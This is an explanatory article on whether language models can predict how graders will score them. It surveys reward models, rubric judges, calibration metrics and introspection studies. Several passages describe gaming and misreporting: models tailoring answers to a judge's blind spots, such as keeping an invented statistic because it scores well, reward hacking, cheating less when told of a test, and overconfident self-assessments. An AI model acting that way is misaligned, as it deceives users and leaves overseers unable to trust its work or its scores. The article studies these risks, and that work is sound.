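# Can language models predict how their graders will score them, and what follows if they can?

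## Graders, scores and what it means to predict them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of existing writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks such as programming. This further training requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, as do the tests that rank finished models and the systems that monitor models for misbehavior. A grader is whatever makes that judgment, whether a person, another model or a piece of code. Because a model's training depends on its graders' scores, researchers have begun to ask whether the model can predict those scores, and whether it then writes for the grader even when that means doing the task less well.

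### How a score trains a model

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, a grader gives the response a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on automatic grading criteria, states the objective compactly. For a prompt $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and a response $y$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes, training looks for the internal settings $\theta$ that give the highest average reward $s$:

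$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Only $s$ represents quality in this expression, so if the grader gives a bad response a high score, training produces more responses like it. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let them compare its early and late behavior.

The reward can come from several kinds of grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and it can then score far more responses than people could read. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls such preference data a proxy, needed because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the choice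 between two poems as a typical case, because neither is correct but a reader can still prefer one. When there is a right answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, code can grade the response without relying on anyone's preference.

Many useful tasks are less open-ended than writing a poem but harder to check than a sum, and developers increasingly use rubrics to grade them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria that specifies what different levels of performance look like. A grader scores the response on each criterion, and the weighted sum of those scores is the reward. *RubricArmor* uses a simpler scheme, in which a model judge (a language model prompted to score responses) marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction passed.

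Some rubrics apply to every prompt, such as the lists of principles in Bai and colleagues' constitutional AI method (2022). Others apply to only one prompt, and a model can write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and turned it into 7 to 20 items, which it labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. When one model writes the criteria and another applies them, training can continue for a long time without a person reading any of the responses.

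### Scores in benchmarks and monitoring

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of some 200 pages on their testing, illustrates how many graders are now used to test one model. On a benchmark of legal work, a model judge applied expert-written rubrics with a median of 56 criteria per task. Fable 5.1 satisfied about 91% of the criteria but satisfied all of them on only 19% of the tasks, so the headline score depends heavily on how one combines the judge's verdicts. A benchmark of office and e-commerce tasks used code instead of a model judge to inspect the finished files and the changes in the relevant apps.

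Other graders looked for bad behavior. During training, Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, screened episodes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. After training, an investigator model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a separate judge scored each one on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic also monitors how the model behaves when its own staff use it day to day. Such monitors can often read more than the final answer, because current models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought.

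### Why model judges took over from people

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is cost. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a model for 50 steps on about 320 prompts, with about seven criteria per prompt, and all the judging cost about $12. Model judges can also save time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model judge cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts.

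Lambert dates the shift to model grading to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, which were much more consistent judges than their predecessors. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model judge as a standard substitute for human annotation in both benchmarks and training. It cites Zheng and colleagues' (2023) finding that strong model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another.

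Judges did slightly worse in a more recent check. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people relabeled a sample of judges' decisions about whether a model had gamed its task and whether the accompanying text revealed this. The judges matched the human labels in 88% of comparisons, and the two people matched each other in 93%. The sample had only 15 items per category, and the two people also disagreed with each other in the categories where the judges did worst.

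Agreement rates don't show how errors are distributed. The Manning edition of Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". People disagree with one another and with themselves, but their mistakes partly cancel. Model judges err more regularly. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even the best of them deviate systematically from human judgment. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. A model could learn to anticipate regular errors, so the spread of model judges makes score prediction more pressing than it was when people did the grading.

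In most training runs, another model now grades most outputs, but people are still involved. Lambert observes that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that someone still has to establish the correct answers that benchmarks use. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between responses.

### One summary and four abilities

Suppose a model summarizes a forty-page city report on a bus service and includes the sentence "Ridership rose 12% after the fare cut," a figure that appears nowhere in the report. A model judge then scores the summary without seeing the report. Its rubric has five criteria worth two points each: the summary should be clear, cover the main topics, back its main point with a figure, contain no apparent error, and stay under 150 words. The summary is 180 words long, so it fails on length. The judge can't check the ridership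 figure and passes the summary on the other four criteria, for a score of 8 out of 10. Without the invented sentence, the summary would still be too long and would also lack a figure, so it would score 6.

The model that wrote this might know that the claim is unsupported. It might be able to predict the 8. It might recognize, while writing, that a judge will read the summary. And it might leave the claim in because of the 8. Each of these can be true without the others, though people worried about models that tailor their work to their graders tend to imagine them all together.

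"Knowing" is meant modestly here: the model holds the information that the report gives no ridership figure, and some method can bring that information out, such as asking the model afterwards. A model could know this much and still get the score wrong. It might expect a 4, on the reasonable assumption that anyone grading a summary has the original to hand. To arrive at 8 it needs information about the judge, namely what the judge sees, which criteria it applies and how strictly. The dependence fails in the other direction too. A model that sincerely takes the 12% for a fact could predict the 8 with no trouble, so an accurate score prediction is no sign that the model has noticed anything wrong. (How well stated confidence matches actual correctness, or calibration, is a separate measurement again.)

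Zhang and colleagues tested score prediction directly. They showed a few worked examples to a small model that had been through only the first stage of training, then had it append to each response the scores it expected from an outside judge for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its predictions were well above chance. "Correctness" here means the judge's opinion of correctness, which would be favorable in the bus example. Because the experimenters asked for the predictions, the result shows what a model can do on request. A model with this ability might still write many summaries without ever representing the fact that a judge will read them.

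Models sometimes recognize without prompting that their work will be graded. In the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted episodes in which the model's written output mentioned a grader or reward, excluding those where the prompt described the grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, most long programming episodes fit this description. Anthropic does not think the model was gaming the grader in most of the flagged episodes. A model may realize that someone will check its work but not know what the checker wants, or it may delete the ridership sentence because it expects the check.

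Models that are told they are being tested can differ in how much they change their behavior. In a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in a programming environment that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut, then added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while its successor, Fable 5.2, went from 34% to 7%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from the model working it out. Still, the result supports the distinction that cheema (2026) draws in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* between recognizing a test and behaving differently because of it, so measuring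 one doesn't establish the other.

The remaining case is the model that keeps the claim because of the 8. A useful test for this is whether the model would drop the sentence if it believed that the judge had the report. The sentence's presence in the summary is weak evidence, since the model may simply have made a mistake. Finding invented figures in all the model's summaries wouldn't help either. If judges have rewarded specific figures over thousands of training episodes, the model will have acquired a habit of supplying them, which it can follow without predicting a score or thinking about a judge.

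Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, showed that a model can learn to fit its answers to a description of its grader. The model's task was to say whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. Each prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was, and the reward depended on that label. With the most suggestible evaluators, approving a wrong sum earned more reward than correcting it. After training, the experimenters told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level it had not seen in training. It approved 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and the rate rose again when the label indicated a more suggestible evaluator. In three of the nine training runs, the model did not learn to adjust its answers to the label. Because the training deliberately rewarded this adjustment, the experiment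 doesn't show how often models learn it when nobody intends them to.

### The human simulator

The worry predates today's model judges. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave its best-known statement in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense have registered the tampering. The obvious remedy is therefore to train it, on examples labeled by people, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

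Two different ways of answering would do well in that training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, in terms people understand. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. As long as the people labeling the examples are right, the two give the same answers and earn the same marks, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training should settle on the translator. When the labelers are wrong, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

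The same thing happens with the bus summary if developers train the model to answer "Is every claim in your summary supported?" and have the judge without the report mark the replies. The judge finds the summary plausible, so "yes" counts as correct and the truthful "no" as an error. The model learns to answer by predicting the judge's opinion, while retaining all its information about the ridership figure.

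Christiano and colleagues reasoned about the worst case. They proposed remedies, such as having the person operating the vault write the labels or giving the labelers AI assistance, and dropped each one once they could describe a plausible model that would defeat it. This shows that a human simulator is possible, but not how common one would be.

Harris and colleagues argue that later evidence has made the problem an empirical one. They point to studies in which a model's internal activity reveals whether a claim is true even when the text it produces is misleading. These studies are good evidence that models hold information their answers leave out, but much weaker evidence that the answers follow the evaluator's beliefs, because a model can fail to report what it knows for other reasons. Harris and colleagues also cite results that count against a pure simulator. Burns and colleagues (2023)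 trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' errors but not others. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to persist, since a simple rule that reproduces them improves the model's fit on many examples at once. A judge that never sees the source document makes this kind of error whenever it accepts an invented figure.

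## How well models know whether their own answers are right

The model that invented a ridership figure may contain information that the figure is unsupported. Researchers studied whether models have this kind of information about their own answers before they studied whether models could predict a grader's score. In a typical experiment, a model answers questions whose answers the experimenters know and gives the probability that each of its answers is right.

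### Scoring a stated probability

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right has an ECE of 0.30.

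A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. If the same model stated 60% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

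The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that the report with the lowest expected penalty is the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. The expected penalties for reporting 0.7 and for reporting 0.95 are:

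$$0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$$

$$0.7\times0.05^2+0.3\times0.95^2\approx0.27$$

The bolder report lowers the penalty when the answer is right, but raises it by more when the answer is wrong. In general, reporting $q$ when the true chance is $p$ has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$, which is lowest when $q=p$. Without the squaring, exaggeration would lower the expected penalty. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, and the true chance were 0.7, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 0.95 would give only 0.32.

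### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, they showed a model a question and its own answer with the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples they became reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question helped further, though less for programs and long mathematical solutions.

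The second probe, P(IK), has the model estimate, before answering, the chance that it knows the answer. The experimenters had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained it to predict the share of correct attempts from the question alone. On new trivia questions, its predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. They also changed sensibly when the prompt included information that its training had never included. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

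New kinds of task were harder. After training on trivia alone, the model still ranked arithmetic problems well (0.93), but its ranking was weaker on Python programming (0.69) and on a story-completion task called LAMBADA (0.61). It gave uniformly low probabilities on the stories, and its Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Adding stories and other tasks to the training cut the score to 0.11. A model that can judge its chances on one kind of question may need more training to do so on another.

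Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The RLHF model they tried looked badly calibrated, but rescaling its probabilities fixed most of the problem. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that rescaling could not fix.

### Rewarding honest confidence

When answers are checkable, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$, and it receives

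$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is again 1 or 0. A wrong answer stated with full confidence now earns −1, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by choosing answers it knows are wrong, even though it can be perfectly calibrated about them. By the formula above, an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p^2-(q-p)^2$. Honest confidence makes the second term zero, and the remaining $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules lack this guarantee. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with honest confidence, would get a reward of about −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and report zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

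Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on this task and on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
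|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary training on the trained task and far better calibrated. Compared with the starting model, ordinary training lowered ECE on the trained task but raised it elsewhere. In both settings, the ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, which is the pattern a model would produce by stating nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE fell on the trained task only because it was right more often than before, which brought its accuracy closer to its uniformly high confidence.

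Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier, trained to spot that model's errors, came fairly close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets, but it requires running a second large model. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on those datasets is still large, and the RLCR-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

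### Overconfidence in recent models

Commercial models vary widely in how well they judge their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, where lower is better. With four options, guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The better models were sometimes underconfident. On questions whose answers they had no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, they stated about 25% but guessed right more often than that.

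Difficulty explains part of the variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were underconfident on easy science and English questions, and became more overconfident as the questions demanded more precise answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents on question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers came with stated confidence above 80%.

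A model's confidence in an answer also seems to depend on who gave it. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model to check its own work.

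In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 Python tasks before starting them, when they had no answer to inspect. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose tasks so that a model would fail about half of them. The models' choices made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models took fewer contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and roughly broke even.

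Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found a similar bias on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

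Seeing the finished work may not help models judge whether it is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had fresh copies of three models estimate the chance that the same model would succeed at each of 100 software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before the work began, but it succeeded at 22% of the tasks. Copies that reviewed the completed code gave average estimates of 61% to 77%, against success rates of 22% to 35%. They were also slightly worse at separating successes from failures than copies that had seen only the task and the original code, though that difference could be noise. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so adjusting the ordinary reviewers' estimates afterwards would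 have worked at least as well.

Models can also badly overrate their chances in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that proved to be clearly stated and still open, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). It did better on the conjectures it was more confident about, settling 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Because the model chose the conjectures, it probably tended to pick those whose difficulty it most underestimated, so the gap between its estimates and its results may exaggerate its overconfidence about conjectures in general.

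### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model could estimate how likely its answer is to be right by using information about its own workings that no outsider has, which philosophers call privileged access. It could also base the estimate on how hard such questions usually are, which another model could do just as well. The two methods can produce equally good estimates, so researchers test for privileged access by having a second model predict whether the first model's answers are right.

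In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model on the first one's behavior and gave it the same test. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior through further training, its self-predictions matched the new behavior better than the old, even though they had not trained it to predict the new behavior.

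Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes its reply and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway it. Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

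Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that these models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training. They tested models without that training by comparing each model's judgments about sentences with the probabilities it assigned to them. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting on itself.

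The evidence on correctness also points mostly against privileged access. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it would get right, and its predictions were accurate 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, reached 78.2%. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen's predictions were more accurate than Llama's, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

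Such averages may obscure a small advantage that models have in predicting their own correctness. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity as it read the question or another model's. Both kinds of classifier did about equally well. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions, so one model's activity could often predict another's correctness. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues think the difference reflects whether a particular model has retrieved a fact from memory. Their finding fits an early test by Kadavath and colleagues of two models with different training data, in which each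 model gave slightly higher P(IK) scores to the questions that only it could answer.

Models do no better at describing their broader tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their measured behavior (0.24), and their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it just as strongly (0.28). Frontier models showed no clear advantage. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

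*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than other models' explanations of the same answers did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) concludes from the earlier studies that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. At least when models judge whether their answers are correct, any private information they have seems to add little to a general sense of which questions are difficult. An outside model with a good record of a model's past answers can therefore estimate that model's errors about as well as the model itself can.

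### Predicting a fact and predicting an opinion

Correctness is fairly easy to define. The city report either contains the 12% figure or it doesn't, whoever checks, so each prediction has an outcome of 1 or 0, as the Brier score requires. Some cases are awkward even in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra answered two of the conjectures by exploiting conditions missing from the problem statements, and Khaitan and colleagues did not count these answers as solutions. They could still settle the matter by checking the original problems.

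The bus summary's 8 out of 10, by contrast, holds only for a particular judge, rubric and view of the evidence, so a prediction has to specify all three. Even then, the judge may score the same text differently on two occasions, so the right forecast may be a range of scores. Researchers have since adapted RLCR to predicting judges' scores. A proper scoring rule still rewards the model for reporting the score it expects, but for the bus summary that score is 8, even if the model knows that the ridership figure is invented.

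## Predicting the score a model judge will give

Two studies from 2026 measured how well models predict a judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues had small models write an answer and then predict five scores that a judge would give it. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, in *RPRA*, had models predict a single grade before answering. Both studies found models that did better than random guessing, but this is easy because judges tend to give many answers similar scores. A model can beat random guessing by always predicting the judge's usual score, without considering its own answer.

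### Five predictions per answer

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides human ratings of 21,362 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues had their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, predict a whole-number score from 0 to 9 for each of these attributes. GPT-5.4 then scored the answer without seeing the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues measured how close the predicted scores $s$ were to the judge's scores $j$ with the formula

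$$c(s,j)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}(s,j)}{9}\right)^{2}$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and score over the five attributes. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions that all miss by nine points give 0. Zhang and colleagues call this calibration, but it involves no probabilities, so "score agreement" is a clearer name.

Before any special training, Qwen's score agreement on HelpSteer2 prompts was 0.632. The square root of that is about 0.795, so the predictions missed by about 1.8 points, or 20.5% of the nine-point range. This slightly understates the average error because the formula squares each result before averaging. The same conversion gives errors of about 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, 2.5 on Arena-Hard and 2.6 on WildBench, three other collections of open-ended prompts.

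Individual errors could be much larger. When a user asked what type of rifle an AK-47 is, the model wrongly called it a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It predicted a score of 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, but the judge gave it 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness.

### What a fixed guess would score

A model that picked digits at random would miss by 3.7 points on average if the judge's score was 8, and by 2.5 if it was 4 or 5. Qwen's average miss of 1.8 on HelpSteer2 is clearly better than random guessing, but its 2.6 on WildBench is less impressive.

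A fairer test is whether the model beats the best fixed guess, such as always predicting 8 for coherence and 3 for complexity. Random guessing does as well, on average, as a fixed guess picked at random, so the best fixed guess does at least as well and usually much better. Zhang and colleagues don't report this baseline in their main results or appendices. They knew about the problem, since they warn that a model could get most of a simpler reward by predicting near the judge's average.

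The human ratings in HelpSteer2 allow a rough estimate of how well always guessing each attribute's median would do. Wang and colleagues give each attribute's standard deviation on their original scale of 0 to 4, and these average 0.93. Zhang and colleagues doubled the ratings to fit their scale, which makes the average 1.86. The average distance from the median can't exceed the standard deviation, so these guesses would miss by at most 1.86 points on average and have a score agreement of at least 0.63. In many distributions the average distance is closer to four-fifths of the standard deviation, which would make the error about 1.5 points and the score agreement about 0.70.

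By this estimate, the untrained model did about as well as a fixed guess, or somewhat worse. Llama-3-8B-Base, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, had a score agreement of only 0.501 and would have done clearly worse than a fixed guess. The estimate uses human ratings of other models' answers, and GPT-5.4's scores for Qwen may have been more or less spread out than those ratings. Even so, it casts doubt on the claim that the ability is "largely present" before training.

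The untrained model also seems to be making fixed guesses in the two sample conversations that Zhang and colleagues print, one on the rifle question and the other about a flashcard program that kept shutting down. It predicted the same five scores for both answers: 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. Two conversations are too few to establish a pattern, but there was good reason to predict lower scores for both answers.

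Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the judge's score was among the five digits the model considered most likely. On HelpSteer2 it was in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random. This baseline is also weak, because the doubled human ratings can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and a fixed list of those five digits would contain every one of them. The judge, GPT-5.4, sometimes gave odd scores, which the list would miss, but the list could still easily beat 50%.

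How accurate a fixed guess is depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges built on GPT-OSS used most of a 1-to-10 scale to grade mathematics, whereas Qwen3 judges gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, so always guessing 10 would predict their scores fairly well. Judges are also inconsistent, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges scored the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one.

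Researchers who compare judges with people face the same problem and have a standard correction for it. Cohen's kappa takes the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ and the rate $p_e$ expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied this correction to 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Score predictions need a similar correction, with the fixed guess as the baseline.

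### Training on the judge's scores

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to predict better, alternating between two phases. The first was reinforcement learning, with a reward for both good answers and accurate predictions:

$$r=0.7\,q+0.3\,c$$

Here $c$ is the score agreement and $q$ is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. Complexity and verbosity don't count towards $q$, because more of them isn't always better. If the model left out its predictions or wrote them in the wrong format, the reward was −1. The bad rifle answer would have earned about 0.40. The trained model's correct answer to the same question would have earned about 0.92, with predictions that were off by 0.8 points on average.

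Zhang and colleagues squared the agreement term to penalize large errors more heavily, but squaring actually makes the penalty for large errors smaller relative to the penalty for small ones. A four-point error lowers the squared term by only about 3.3 times as much as a one-point error, compared with four times as much without squaring. Squaring does, however, discourage the model from predicting a middling score when the judge is likely to give a high or low one. If the judge is equally likely to give 2 or 8 on every attribute, predicting 5 and predicting 8 both earn 0.67 on average without squaring. With squaring, 5 earns 0.44 and 8 earns 0.56, so the model does better by predicting one of the likely scores.

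In the second phase, the researchers took answers the model had written, replaced its predicted scores with the judge's actual scores, and trained it to produce the judge's scores. They trained it only on the five scores, so this phase did not directly change how the model wrote its answers. They also chose examples evenly from across the scale, since the model would otherwise have seen few very low or very high scores.

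After 15 rounds of this on 160 prompts, the model's score agreement on HelpSteer2 rose from 0.632 to 0.731, and its average error fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. A comparison model that had only the reinforcement learning, on about 5,000 prompts, reached an agreement of 0.675. The first model received more feedback than its 160 prompts suggest, because it wrote eight answers each time it saw a prompt, and the judge scored about 19,000 answers in all.

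Most of the gain came from the second phase. When the researchers skipped the reinforcement learning updates, the answers got no better, but score agreement still reached 0.696. Better answers that were easier to score therefore do not fully explain the improvement in prediction.

Some of the gain may come from learning the judge's usual scores, which would help even a model that predicted the same scores for every answer. But the trained model seems to have learned more than that. It was accurate across the range of the judge's scores, whereas the untrained model did worse at the extremes. It also correctly predicted the judge's helpfulness scores for two sample answers, an 8 for the good rifle answer and a 5 for a mediocre answer about the flashcard program. The accuracy across the range would be stronger evidence if it were shown for each attribute separately, because a model that had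 learned only that coherence scores are usually high and complexity scores usually low would do fairly well at both ends of the scale.

If guessing the same score every time would miss by 1.5 to 1.9 points, the trained model's error was roughly 10% to 30% smaller. The model could therefore predict the score of a particular answer modestly better than a fixed guess. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, so how much the results would vary between runs is also unclear.

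### Judges the model never trained on

The training might have taught the model how GPT-5.4 in particular scores answers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same answers. The table shows their results for Qwen before and after training, converted to average errors in points.

| Prompts | GPT-5.4 (used in training) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
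|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 2.1 → 1.6 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 2.5 → 2.0 | 3.0 → 2.3 | 2.5 → 2.0 |
| WildBench | 2.6 → 2.0 | 3.1 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 1.9 |

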